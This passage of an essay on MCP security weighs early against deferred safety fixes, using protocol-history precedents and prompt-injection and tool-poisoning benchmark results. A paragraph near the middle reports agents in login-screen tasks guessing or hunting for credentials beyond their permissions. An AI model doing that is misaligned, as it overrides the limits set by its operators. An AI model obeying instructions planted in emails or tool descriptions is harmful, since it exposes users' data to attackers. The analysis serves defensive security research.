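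3-D Secure is a better illustration of what MCP's designers feared than SET, the usual cautionary tale. SET's backers spent years on it, but shops kept using SSL. SET was easy to abandon because so little depended on it. 3-D Secure was poorly designed but succeeded, and hundreds of millions of people were enrolled by the time researchers examined it closely.

### A mandate withdrawn and a product cancelled

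IPsec is a set of methods for encrypting and authenticating internet traffic packet by packet. In 1995, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published its first specification of IPv6, the successor to the internet's basic protocol, and made IPsec part of any full implementation. In 2011, RFC 6434, the IETF's revised requirements for IPv6 devices, changed IPsec from a requirement to a recommendation.

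The mandate required manufacturers to include IPsec but never required anyone to switch it on. Two machines using IPsec also need a way to agree on secret keys and verify each other's identity, and the earlier requirements only recommended automatic key management. Meanwhile, web applications used SSL and its successor TLS for encryption, and IPsec was used mainly in private company networks. RFC 6434 acknowledged that other forms of security could suit some devices better, and that simple hardware such as sensors might not justify the full system.

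No single budget records the total cost of requiring IPsec in every IPv6 device, because each manufacturer paid its own share. IPv6 spread slowly, mainly because it could not communicate directly with IPv4 and because network operators found ways to share IPv4 addresses. IPsec was useful, but it was a mistake to assume that every device would need the same protection in the same place. Correcting the text of the standard took little more than changing "must" to "should."

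During the 1980s Digital Equipment Corporation built the VAX security kernel, a small, carefully verified layer of software that ran several operating systems on one VAX computer while keeping their data apart. Digital aimed for A1, the highest security rating that the US government then awarded. In 1990 Paul Karger and colleagues reported that the kernel ran well enough for its developers to do much of their own work on it. Digital cancelled it the same year, before selling any copies.

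The design appears to have worked, and the usual explanation for the cancellation is that Digital did not expect enough customers. But security is harder to separate from that outcome than in the IPsec case, because high assurance means specifying, checking and documenting every change, which makes a product slow to adapt while the market changes. Digital lost most of a decade's skilled work. A company that demanded the same standard of proof for an AI host application today would face a similar risk, because its competitors would be releasing new versions every few weeks.

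In the two-period model, SET, the IPsec mandate and the VAX kernel are evidence that C can be high and p low. They provide little evidence about R, the cost of removing a failed design and the term that worried MCP's designers most, because none of them left behind a bad design that others could not remove.

### Leaving room for a measure

Builders can prepare for a safety measure without settling its design. Model Context Protocol (2024), the launch specification, let hosts and servers negotiate which features they supported, so a newer program could add features without breaking an older one. The later release candidate puts the protocol version in every request, so a server can identify which rules the caller is following.

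Preparing for the narrower mailbox permission might mean adding a standard place in each request for the user's identity and any limits on access, even if most servers ignored it at first. That would take a few paragraphs of specification and a few lines of code. The full mechanism would take far more work, because people would have to agree on how to describe a set of emails, design a consent screen that users understood, and rewrite every email server to enforce the permission.

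Extensions also allow a strict rule to apply only where it is needed. Soria Parra gave the example of healthcare data, where a working group might bar a host connected to a medical-records server from connecting to any other server, so that the records can't leave through one. If the core protocol contained the same rule, a user could not find a conference invitation with one server and book a flight with another.

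Leaving room for safety features in a protocol protects nobody until someone uses it, which can take a long time. MCP launched with several ways for a server to help an application, but its designers estimated that more than 95 percent of integrations used only one of them, tools. Many hosts didn't support the others, so developers had little reason to build for them, which the designers called "a chicken and egg problem." An optional permission field could easily go unused for the same reason.

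How well this approach addresses the three failures depends on why each one happened. It works well for IPsec, because IPv6 already had a general way to attach extra information to a packet. IPv6's designers could have left a place for IPsec and let each kind of device adopt it as needed, which is roughly the position the IETF eventually took.

A reserved field would have solved only part of SET's problem. A standard place in the browser for a bank to approve a payment would have made it easier to try several designs, and Jarupunphol and Mitchell suggested that browsers come with SET wallets already installed. But merchants would still have needed a reason to adopt a design, and a reserved field could not have given them one.

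Reserving a space for safety features and filling it in later would not have worked for the VAX kernel, because high assurance depends on how engineers build the whole system. The nearest equivalent on an agent platform is the separation between tool servers. If servers could read each other's data from the start, developers would write software that relied on it, and that would be hard to reverse, even with a new protocol version. MCP's launch specification already required the host to keep servers apart.

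## Whether stronger models will solve the problem

If the next few generations of models stop obeying instructions hidden in strangers' emails, a permission system built to contain that weakness will have been wasted work. In the two-period model, p would then be close to zero, and waiting would almost always be the better choice. Test results from 2026 give more reason to hope for this improvement than there was a year earlier.

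### What the turbojet comparison supports

Fang and colleagues summarize an argument based on LeCun's turbojet comparison, in which a better turbojet is also a safer one, and on findings that safety improves with scale. In this argument, attacks through tools are a special case of prompt injection. Fang and colleagues cite Joel Burget's 2024 post *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* for the turbojet line.

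In a passage quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun predicted that AI would become safe the way cars and airplanes did, through "a process of iterative refinement", and said this would not be easy. On this account, jets became safer because engineers kept working on their safety. LeCun also accepted that mistakes along the way "may hurt some people". He was discussing superhuman AI, and he is a poor source to cite for the claim that bigger language models will be safer. According to the same post, he agrees that auto-regressive models, which generate text one token at a time, are uncontrollable, but he thinks they are too weak to be a threat.

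The comparison with engines is still partly right. An engine that breaks apart stops producing thrust, so a manufacturer that wants power also needs reliability. An assistant that abandons a hotel booking to forward password-reset messages has likewise failed at its job, which gives developers a commercial reason to train that behavior away. But attackers, unlike metal fatigue, change their methods when the old ones stop working, and they can use stronger models too. Agents are also useful largely because they follow instructions, and a model that can carry out an intricate request from its user may be equally good at carrying out one from a stranger.

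Evidence from ordinary chatbots does not settle whether stronger models will solve the problem. Fang and colleagues note that earlier safety research mostly studied jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and wants forbidden output. In the mailbox attack, the user is innocent, and the attacker wants the assistant to do something ordinary, such as forward an email, for the wrong person.

### Two tests that disagree

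SafeMCP, a 2025 pilot, bears directly on this argument, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Fang and colleagues tested eight models on 20 tasks in a simulated online shop and a text-based crafting game. They used six attack methods and planted attacks both in the tools' descriptions and in what the tools returned, which makes 20 × 6 × 2 = 240 trials. The figure for one model under one method therefore appears to rest on only about 40 trials.

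They mainly measured the attack success rate, the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's aim. The rate for direct attacks, the simplest of the six methods, ranged from 10 percent for Doubao to 67 percent for Qwen3-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers).

These results partly support the view that Fang and colleagues oppose. Direct attacks succeeded against the larger Qwen3-32B 33 percent of the time, half the rate for the 14-billion-parameter version. They succeeded 21 percent of the time against GPT-4o and 26 percent against the smaller GPT-4o-mini. In both pairs, the larger model did better under all six methods.

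In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion, that more capable models are often more susceptible to malicious tools. They built 1,348 test cases from 45 real MCP servers, each with an added malicious tool whose description contained a false rule about using the legitimate ones. Across 20 model configurations, the attacks succeeded 36.5 percent of the time on average. The highest rate was 72.8 percent, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

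Both studies tested Alibaba's Qwen3 models. SafeMCP ran them with reasoning on, meaning the model works through a problem in writing before it answers, while MCPTox ran them with reasoning both on and off.

| Model | SafeMCP, direct attack | SafeMCP, mean of six methods | MCPTox, reasoning on | MCPTox, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | not tested | not tested | 41.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 67% | 56% | 27.1% | 5.1% |
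| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 31% | 58.5% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | not tested | not tested | 50.6% | 17.2% |

With reasoning on, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 14-billion one in SafeMCP and worse in MCPTox, probably because the two teams defined a successful attack differently. In SafeMCP, Fang and colleagues used a content-moderation filter, which flags harmful text, and took several of their attack methods from research on jailbreaking. In MCPTox, Wang and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the model used a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. Actions such as reading a file or sending an email contain nothing for a content filter to flag. A larger model may well be better both at refusing forbidden requests and at following an attacker's complicated but innocent-looking rule.

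The way the MCPTox attacks failed fits this explanation. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model that refused most often, recognized and rejected fewer than 3 percent of them. Most failed because the model ignored the planted rule. In 18.9 percent of failures, the model called the malicious tool itself, which Wang and colleagues counted as a failure only because the attack was supposed to be stealthy. Attacks succeeded 14.9 percent of the time against the older GPT-3.5-turbo, compared with 61.8 percent against GPT-4o-mini, but the older model's apparent safety may partly have been an inability to follow the attacker's instructions.

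MCPTox doesn't show that vulnerability rises steadily with size, since the 14-billion-parameter model was less vulnerable than the 8-billion one and the 235-billion model was less vulnerable than the 32-billion one. Reasoning, however, made models of all four sizes more vulnerable.

Wang and colleagues also tested how closely attacks through tools resemble other prompt injection. They took attacks from InjecAgent, a benchmark that hides instructions in the text tools return, and moved them into tool descriptions. Against Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, these attacks succeeded 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 41.8 percent for attacks designed for descriptions. Wang and colleagues still classify poisoned descriptions as a specialized form of prompt injection, so the "special case" argument is right about the category. But a developer who tested only with the InjecAgent attacks could report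 an attack success rate near zero for an agent that fails about two times in five against attacks designed for descriptions.

### Injection rates in 2026

Much better figures appear in recent system cards, the test reports that developers publish with new models. One test tries to hijack a browser-controlling agent with hostile web content. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reported that, with safeguards off, 50.7 percent of attempts succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5 percent against Opus 4.8 and 5.9 percent against Mythos Preview. With safeguards on, the rate for Opus 4.8 fell to 0.5 percent. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software.

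Models that operate a computer through its screen have also become better at resisting attacks. In February 2026, a single attempt against Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards, according to VentureBeat. In the same kind of test for Claude Fable 5.1's September system card, Anthropic found that 0.07 percent of attempts succeeded.

The same card includes results from a broader benchmark, which the security firm Gray Swan created with model developers and British and American government institutes. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks from public competitions because they worked against many models. A single attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1 percent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 1.0 percent of the time. The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2 percent after 15 attempts, and most others had rates between 24 and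 53 percent. The test conditions differed, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's general safety classifiers on, while Gray Swan tested competitors through their public services.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow malicious instructions in some circumstances. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced replacements for the Fable 5.1 generation in November.

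This progress supports waiting, but greater capability may not have caused it. Anthropic calls preventing prompt injection one of its highest priorities for agents, and it trains and tests its models for resistance. If resistance came automatically with capability, frontier models from different developers would be unlikely to differ by a factor of nine to fifty on one benchmark. Small models can improve too, as Pogorelec (2026) reported of Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) claims more generally that AI safety "will not be solved on its own." A platform that waits for better models is relying on another company's safety work, which can be reasonable as long as that company keeps doing the work and the platform's users run that company's latest models.

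A reported rate also depends on the version of the test. The Decoder gave Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0 percent after 15 attempts. Anthropic's September card, which added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its reported results, gives 4.8 percent for the same model. Anthropic had also changed which safety software was running, so the harder test may not account for the whole difference. Comparing developers is even harder. As VentureBeat noted, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors and reported a robustness score instead of an attack success rate.

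### Attackers who adapt

Anthropic warns in the September card that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. It cites *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which Nasr and colleagues got past existing defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection using stronger, adaptive attacks, which change in response to what the model does.

Anthropic approximates such an attacker with Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that improves its attacks through practice. In 2026 Gray Swan developed a stronger version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. Both versions made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models with reasoning on. Injection probes are separate checks that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

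| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with injection probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |

Opus 5's rate rose from under 3 percent to over 90 percent when only the attacker changed. With the probes off, Sonnet 5 did best against both attackers despite being in a lower tier than Opus 5, so the ranking again does not match capability.

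Fable 5.1's result supports the stronger-model view more than it first appears to. Safety software that watches for cyberattacks had diverted about 64 percent of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.1 percent (at 95 percent confidence). The software may also have diverted the most aggressive attacks, leaving Fable 5.1 with easier ones. Real users would still have been using the two models together, and in that combination a safeguard against one danger increased exposure to another. Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

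Anthropic considers this test harsher than real life because the attacker practised on the same scenarios it was later scored on. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. This is a fair point about attacks on one company's private assistant, but it is weaker for a popular host application, which an attacker can install and practise on unobserved.

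### A thousand attempts

Even a very low success rate can be too high if attackers can try many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ.

On Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. At that rate, 1,000 attempts give about a 63 percent chance of at least one success. To keep that chance below 1 percent, the single-attempt rate would have to be about 0.001 percent, a hundred times lower.

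Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the next. In practice, some scenarios are easy to attack and others nearly impossible, so repeated attempts usually succeed less often than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an earlier Gray Swan test that show this difference. The table lists them alongside VentureBeat's figures for Opus 4.6 operating a computer and Anthropic's September figures for Fable 5.

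| Model | Success rate for one attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |

Suppose, as an extreme case, that 1 percent of attempts succeed against one assistant in ten and none succeed against the other nine. The average success rate is 0.1 percent. After 1,000 attempts on each assistant, about 10 percent of the assistants will have failed, but the formula gives 63 percent. The formula can also give too low a figure, because an attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next attempt.

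If an attacker sends one email to a million assistants on a platform, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of obeying it, the expected number of thefts is 1,000, whether or not the assistants fail independently. The thefts may come in clusters, because assistants that run the same model tend to fail on the same email. An attacker who has found wording that works can therefore send it to everyone.

Growing use can cancel out an improvement in the model. If an assistant faces 100 attacks a year and 1 percent succeed, that is one successful attack a year on average. Cutting the success rate to 0.1 percent leaves that average unchanged if attacks rise to 1,000 a year. Each added tool also gives attackers another way in. *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times* (Dhamsania, 2026) reports that Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, measured a 78.3 percent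 attack success rate with five MCP servers connected to one agent. Once an agent trusts one server's output, instructions hidden in that output can affect its calls to the other servers.

Better models still help. Cutting the attack success rate from 10 percent to 0.1 percent prevents 99 percent of the expected thefts if the number of attacks stays the same. In the two-period model, that lowers both H, the harm while people wait, and D, the harm if nobody ever makes the fix, but neither falls to zero. The Decoder reports that OpenAI, like David C, has said that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

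### What no model can repair

Prompt injection is only part of the problem. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, has a beta version of a top ten list for MCP. Its descriptions of the risks suggest how much a better model could help with each, although OWASP doesn't sort them by who could fix them.

| OWASP's category | What a better model could do |
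|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Ignore planted instructions more often |
| Tool poisoning | Distrust a deceptive description or result, but not see altered code |
| Command injection | Write safer commands, which software must still check |
| Context over-sharing | Repeat less private information, but not keep stored data apart |
| Exposed tokens and secrets | Decline to reveal a password, but not protect one left in a log |
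| Growing permissions | Use fewer permissions, but not withdraw them |
| Supply chain attacks | Little, if the altered code runs outside its view |
| Missing authentication and authorization | Nothing to make a server check its callers |
| Missing audit records | Nothing to create a tamper-proof log |
| Unapproved "shadow" servers | Little, unless someone asks it to look for them |

Dhamsania reports that, by a stricter count, only two of the ten risks lie in text that the agent reads and acts on. The other eight are in the surrounding infrastructure, including credentials, permissions and identity.

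In several of these cases, the model plays no part in the attack. A thief who steals the digital token for a user's mailbox can log in to the mail provider directly. A travel server that doesn't check who is calling will answer an attacker's program as readily as the user's assistant. The fake Postmark package didn't need to deceive the model either. For these weaknesses, if today's fix is the right one, p should stay close to its present value however good the models become.

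People can use stronger models to find and fix flaws in infrastructure. Pogorelec reports that Haiku 5.5 is also better at finding vulnerabilities. A registry could have such a model examine every new package, and server developers could use one to find missing identity checks and write fixes. This is probably the best argument for waiting, since it suggests that some fixes will take less work later even if the flaws don't disappear by themselves. But somebody still has to run the search, and every operator of an affected server has to install the fix. In the meantime, attackers can use similar models to look for the same flaws.

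More capable agents may also try to get past weak controls when no attacker is involved. Anthropic gave its models computer tasks that began at a login screen and supplied no password. All its production models looked for or guessed credentials in every run, and Mythos 5.1 resorted to more extreme workarounds in about 20 percent of runs. Anthropic found that some of its training tasks had rewarded this behavior, and it temporarily removed about half of its computer-use training environments from future runs. Agents like these could guess a tool server's default password even when the user's request is innocent and nobody has planted any instructions.

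## How the cost of a fix changes with time

In the worked protocol case, a later fix cost three times as much as an early one. Many software engineers would call that too low, because of a long-standing rule in their field that a mistake costs ten or even a hundred times more to correct late than early. The evidence for this rule is weaker than its fame suggests, at least within a single project. But a shared standard can become far more expensive to change even if no individual repair takes longer.

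### The hundredfold rule

The software engineer Barry Boehm published the best-known version of the rule that errors cost more to fix later in his 1981 textbook *Software Engineering Economics*. His figures came from large systems at IBM, TRW, GTE and Bell Labs in the 1970s. On his curve for large projects, the cost of correcting an error rose about a hundredfold before delivery, while the curve for small projects was flatter. People also cite a 2002 report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which estimated that inadequate software testing cost the American economy $59.5 billion a year. A much-copied table in that report gives an illustrative example in which a defect costs 30 times as much to fix after release as during early design.

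In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced the citations for the claim that fixes cost more the longer they are delayed, and found that nearly all led to Boehm's book or related works. One later survey listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only Boehm's used real data from several projects. Most of the others were invented examples or gave no source.

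They then looked for the effect in 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014. The teams all used the Team Software Process, in which developers log their work to the minute and record when each defect arose and was removed. To estimate the time per fix, the researchers divided the time spent on each review or test by the number of defects found. The table shows the median in minutes.

| Defect arose during | Fixed in first review | Fixed in unit test | Fixed in integration test | Fixed in system test |
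|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Some late fixes took longer, but the times varied so much that almost none of the differences were statistically significant. The exception was errors from the planning stage, which took 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 in a unit test. Even among the slowest tenth of fixes, the largest increase was threefold. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the rule that late fixes take longer may be a relic of punch-card programming, or may hold only for very large systems.

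Their sample was favourable to late fixes. The median team had six people and the median project lasted 61 days. The Team Software Process is designed to reduce risk early, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it. The records also end at delivery, so they exclude fixes that had to reach customers. Menzies and colleagues accept that a bad early decision about a system's basic architecture may still be too expensive to reverse. They give the example of an aircraft carrier, whose radar displays can change often as long as the overall design and the connections between its parts stay fixed. MCP is a connection of this kind, so a bad early decision about its design may also be too expensive to reverse.

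### From one repair to thousands

In that study, a fix was complete once a developer had made it and checked it. With a shared standard, every developer who uses the standard then has to make the change too. Suppose the narrower mailbox permission takes S days to design and k days to add to each of N programs. The total work is

S + k·N.

If S is 200, k is 2 and there are 100 email programs, the change takes 400 days. If the maintainers wait until there are 5,000 programs, it takes 10,200 days, about 25 times as long. Each program still needs only two days, so this result is consistent with Menzies and colleagues' findings. The increase comes entirely from growth in the installed base, meaning the copies and deployments already in use that the change must reach.

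Coding agents could offset much of this growth. If they cut the work on each program from two days to a fifth of a day, the late change would take 1,200 days, only three times as many as the early one. But an agent can't update a program whose developer has stopped maintaining it, and it can't make thousands of independent developers switch at the same time.

### Whether code gets safer with age

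Old software could also become safer as people find and repair its flaws, so some problems might shrink while safety work is deferred. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter tested this on OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long put security first. They traced 140 vulnerabilities, reported over seven and a half years, to the versions that introduced them.

Sixty-two percent of the vulnerabilities were already present in the first version studied, mainly because so much of its code survived. At least 61 percent of the lines in the final version had not changed since the first. Reports of these original flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, so the code was improving, but slowly. Half of the original flaws that people eventually reported had survived for at least 2.6 years. According to a statistical model, people had found about 68 percent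 of the original flaws by the end, which would leave around 40 undiscovered.

Earlier evidence from Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* was less encouraging, because it could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and added the Firefox browser. They found that both became less vulnerable, although newer developers did not necessarily write safer code.

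All these studies count reported flaws, and the number reported depends partly on how hard people look. Ozment and Schechter warned that vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched or for how long. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that Anthropic's model found. It let an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responded over TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Old code had been safer partly because it was expensive to search, and that protection is disappearing.

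### Securing new code first

Google has used the age of code to prioritize work on Android, its phone operating system. Many of Android's worst flaws were memory-safety errors, which let a program read or overwrite memory it should not access. The older languages C and C++ allow these errors, while languages such as Rust prevent most of them. Around 2019, the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code in place.

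Google (2024) explains why this can work. If flaws have an average lifetime of λ years and disappear at a steady rate, the share left after t years is

e^(−t/λ).

If flaws last 2.5 years on average and decay exponentially, five-year-old code has e^(−2), or about 14 percent, as many flaws per line as new code. Rewriting the oldest code would therefore remove few flaws for the effort. In Google's simulation, the number of vulnerabilities fell even while the amount of unsafe code was still growing. The exact curve is uncertain because a similar exponential model did not fit the OpenBSD data.

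The results on Android have been good. Memory-safety errors fell from 76 percent of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, and *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that they had dropped below 20 percent for the first time. The number of these errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 according to The Hacker News (2025), so the smaller share is not just the result of an increase in other flaws.

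Secure code also took less work. According to Vander Stoep, reviews of Rust changes took about 25 percent less time than reviews of C++ changes, and the team had to roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. He estimates 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 per million in the older languages. The Rust estimate is based on a single flaw that the team caught before release in about 5 million lines of code, and researchers have had less time to examine that code. These caveats could change the ratio considerably, but not nearly enough to close a thousandfold gap.

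Android is a good precedent for deferring the rewriting of old code, but not for deferring safety work in general, because the improvement depended on changing how developers wrote new code years earlier. On an agent platform, the equivalent would be to give developers a secure template for new tool servers now and leave most existing servers alone.

Even the comparison with Android has limits. Android's flaws disappear because Google repairs them and sends out updates, whereas an abandoned tool server keeps its flaws indefinitely. Overly broad mailbox access is also part of a server's design, not a coding error that someone will eventually report and patch, and every new server that copies the design adds to the problem.

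### Five steps to change a standard

Changing such a design requires retrofitting the standard, which means adding a safety measure to a system already in use. For the mailbox permission, the maintainers would first write a specification, and developers of hosts, email servers and mail services would then implement it.

The next step is to get both the host and the server to use it. Limiting a host's request to three emails doesn't help if the server can only request the whole mailbox. The server can't narrow its access if the mail provider only issues tokens for the full mailbox, so each developer can reasonably wait for the others to change first.

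Old and new versions then have to work together for a time, because few users will accept an assistant that stops reading their email. A new host falls back to full access when it connects to an old server. An attacker can exploit this by offering an old server or making a new one appear old. The permission fully protects users only once hosts and mail providers refuse the old method. That breaking change stops older software from working until someone updates it.

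Deferring a fix mainly makes its later steps harder. Writing the specification may take the same effort in five years as it does today, or less if the maintainers have learned something. But there will be more developers to persuade, both versions will have to run for longer, and more abandoned software will stop working when the old version is shut off.

### Why early adopters gain little

Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, explain why a retrofit can stall even when everyone would benefit from it. In their model, each user adopts a security measure once its benefit exceeds its cost, and the benefit grows with x, the fraction of users who have already adopted. They illustrate this with the formula

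B(x) = ln(1 + Q·x), where Q = e^M − 1

and M is the benefit to each user when everyone has adopted.

Suppose adoption costs each user 1 and universal adoption is worth 1.5 to each, a net gain of 0.5. The benefit B(x) only reaches 1 when about 49 percent of users have adopted. Anyone who adopts before that point is worse off, so nobody starts. If free tools halve the cost, the tipping point falls to about 19 percent, which a few large organizations might reach by themselves.

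Measures that prove who sent a message face an extra difficulty, because recipients must decide what to do with unsigned messages. If Bob receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice, and he doesn't know whether she signs her mail, he can't tell whether it is genuine or forged. Accepting unsigned mail gives up most of the benefit of signatures, but rejecting it cuts him off from everyone who hasn't adopted them. If being cut off from all non-adopters is a further loss of 1, and this loss shrinks as more people adopt, the tipping point in the example rises from 49 to about 73 percent. A host deciding whether to require signed tool descriptions would face the same choice, because requiring them would at first mean rejecting nearly every server.

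Some measures avoid the problem because a single organization gets most of the benefit. SSH, a secure way to control a computer remotely, spread quickly because people mostly use it to reach their own organization's machines. A company could switch all its machines and be protected immediately, even if no other company switched. For other measures, Ozment and Schechter suggest getting a group to switch together through a mandate or an agreement, subsidizing early adopters, or bundling the measure with something people already want.

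### Five attempts compared

Five internet technologies show how much the outcome can vary. HTTPS encrypts web traffic and verifies the site's address. Route-origin validation uses RPKI to check that a network is entitled to announce a block of internet addresses. DNSSEC adds signatures to the Domain Name System (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into numerical addresses. OAuth is the authorization standard that MCP uses. UPnP lets devices on a home network find and configure one another.

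| Technology | Start | Position by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | 1994 | 95 to 99 percent of page loads in Chrome |
| Route-origin validation | 2012 | Signed records cover more than half of IPv4 routes |
| DNSSEC | 1997 | Resolvers check signatures for about a third of users, but only about one .com name in twenty has them |
| OAuth | 2007 | Standard across large web services, with no overall count |
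| UPnP | 1999 | Still common in homes, with no overall count; cautious operators disable it |

For its first two decades, HTTPS looked like a partial failure. In 2006, there were fewer than 300,000 of the certificates that secure sites need, while .com alone had 40 million domain names. A certificate cost between $20 and almost $1,000, and browsers tried the insecure version of a site first. Visa and MasterCard required online merchants to use HTTPS, but this did not lead other sites to adopt it.

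Two changes then made HTTPS normal. In 2015 the nonprofit Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically, which removed most of the cost of adoption. Browsers also began warning users about unencrypted pages, and in 2018 Chrome started labelling all of them "not secure." These warnings let a few browser makers put pressure on millions of site owners whom nobody could have persuaded one by one. Google's figures show HTTPS rising from between 30 and 45 percent of Chrome page loads in 2015 to more than 95 percent around 2020. Even so, unencrypted HTTP was hard to phase out. In October 2025 Google said that from October 2026, more than 30 years after HTTPS first appeared, Chrome would ask users' permission before opening public sites without it.

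Internet routing is a closer comparison, because engineers tried to retrofit two kinds of protection to the same installed base. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which addresses they can reach, and the original protocol cannot check those announcements. One proposed remedy, Secure-BGP, verifies a route's whole path. *On incremental deployability* (2018) points out that a network that adopts it alone pays for it without becoming more secure.

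Getting the largest networks to adopt path checking first would not necessarily have helped. *BGP Security in Partial Deployment* (2013) examined a case in which all 13 top-level networks and the smaller networks attached to them, about 20 percent of all networks, adopted it. The improvement in security was "almost imperceptible." Most networks would probably rank security below other considerations when choosing routes. Most of the traffic that used a secure route during an attack would also have reached the right destination without it.

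Route-origin validation confirms only that the network at the end of a path is entitled to the addresses, so an attacker can still forge the rest of the path. But it offers early adopters more. A network that rejects invalid announcements protects its own customers immediately, and an address owner that publishes a signed record is protected by every network that checks it. The regional bodies that allocate addresses provide the signing tools. After AT&T began rejecting invalid routes from its peers in 2019, several other large carriers followed. Networks could adopt route-origin validation one at a time, and it got much further than the stronger measure, which they had to adopt together.

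DNSSEC is older than route-origin validation but has done worse. For it to work, the owner of a name must sign its records, and a resolver, the server that looks up names for users, must check them. Chung and van Rijswijk-Deij explain that either one can defeat the protection, since one expired signature can break it and a faulty resolver can ignore it. Owners who signed early could also lose visitors. *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* (2013) describes users with incompatible resolvers who could no longer reach a signed site. HTTPS has since reduced the benefit of DNSSEC further, because a browser can detect most impostor sites even after a forged DNS answer.

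Checking has spread further than signing, mainly because Google and a few other operators of large resolvers turned on checking for all their users, whereas signing takes a decision for each domain. Incentives can help. In the Netherlands and Sweden, where registries gave discounts for signed names, around half of all names or more are now signed. Automation may help too. More than 30 years after work on DNSSEC began, *Measuring the Deployment of DNSSEC Bootstrapping Using Authenticated Signals*, by Misell, Steurer and colleagues, studied a method for setting up part of the system automatically. IETF Journal's *Security Protocol Failures* argues that such disappointments usually stem less from technical faults than from economics and poor understanding of what users need.

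OAuth is the best precedent for people who want to release a protocol early and fix it later. According to Stanley, in *MCP security isn't inevitable*, early versions exposed access tokens in unsafe places and checked too loosely where to send users after login. Engineers then studied real attacks, advised against the riskiest patterns and wrote tests to check whether implementations followed the safer rules. Guidance published in January 2025 ruled out a method in which users gave their password to the program itself. The gradual approach worked partly because a large service such as Google controls one end of every connection to its users' accounts. When it withdraws an unsafe method, developers have to update their programs or lose access.

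Nobody had comparable control over UPnP. Its designers assumed every device on a local network was trustworthy, and manufacturers built that assumption into millions of cheap routers, printers and cameras that rarely receive updates. In 2013 the security company Rapid7 found that about 80 million internet addresses responded to UPnP discovery requests from outside, although the protocol was meant for home networks. Careful network operators disabled UPnP or blocked it at the network edge, but most other people left it on. Stanley fears a similar split for MCP, in which large companies permit only approved servers and everyone else keeps using risky ones.

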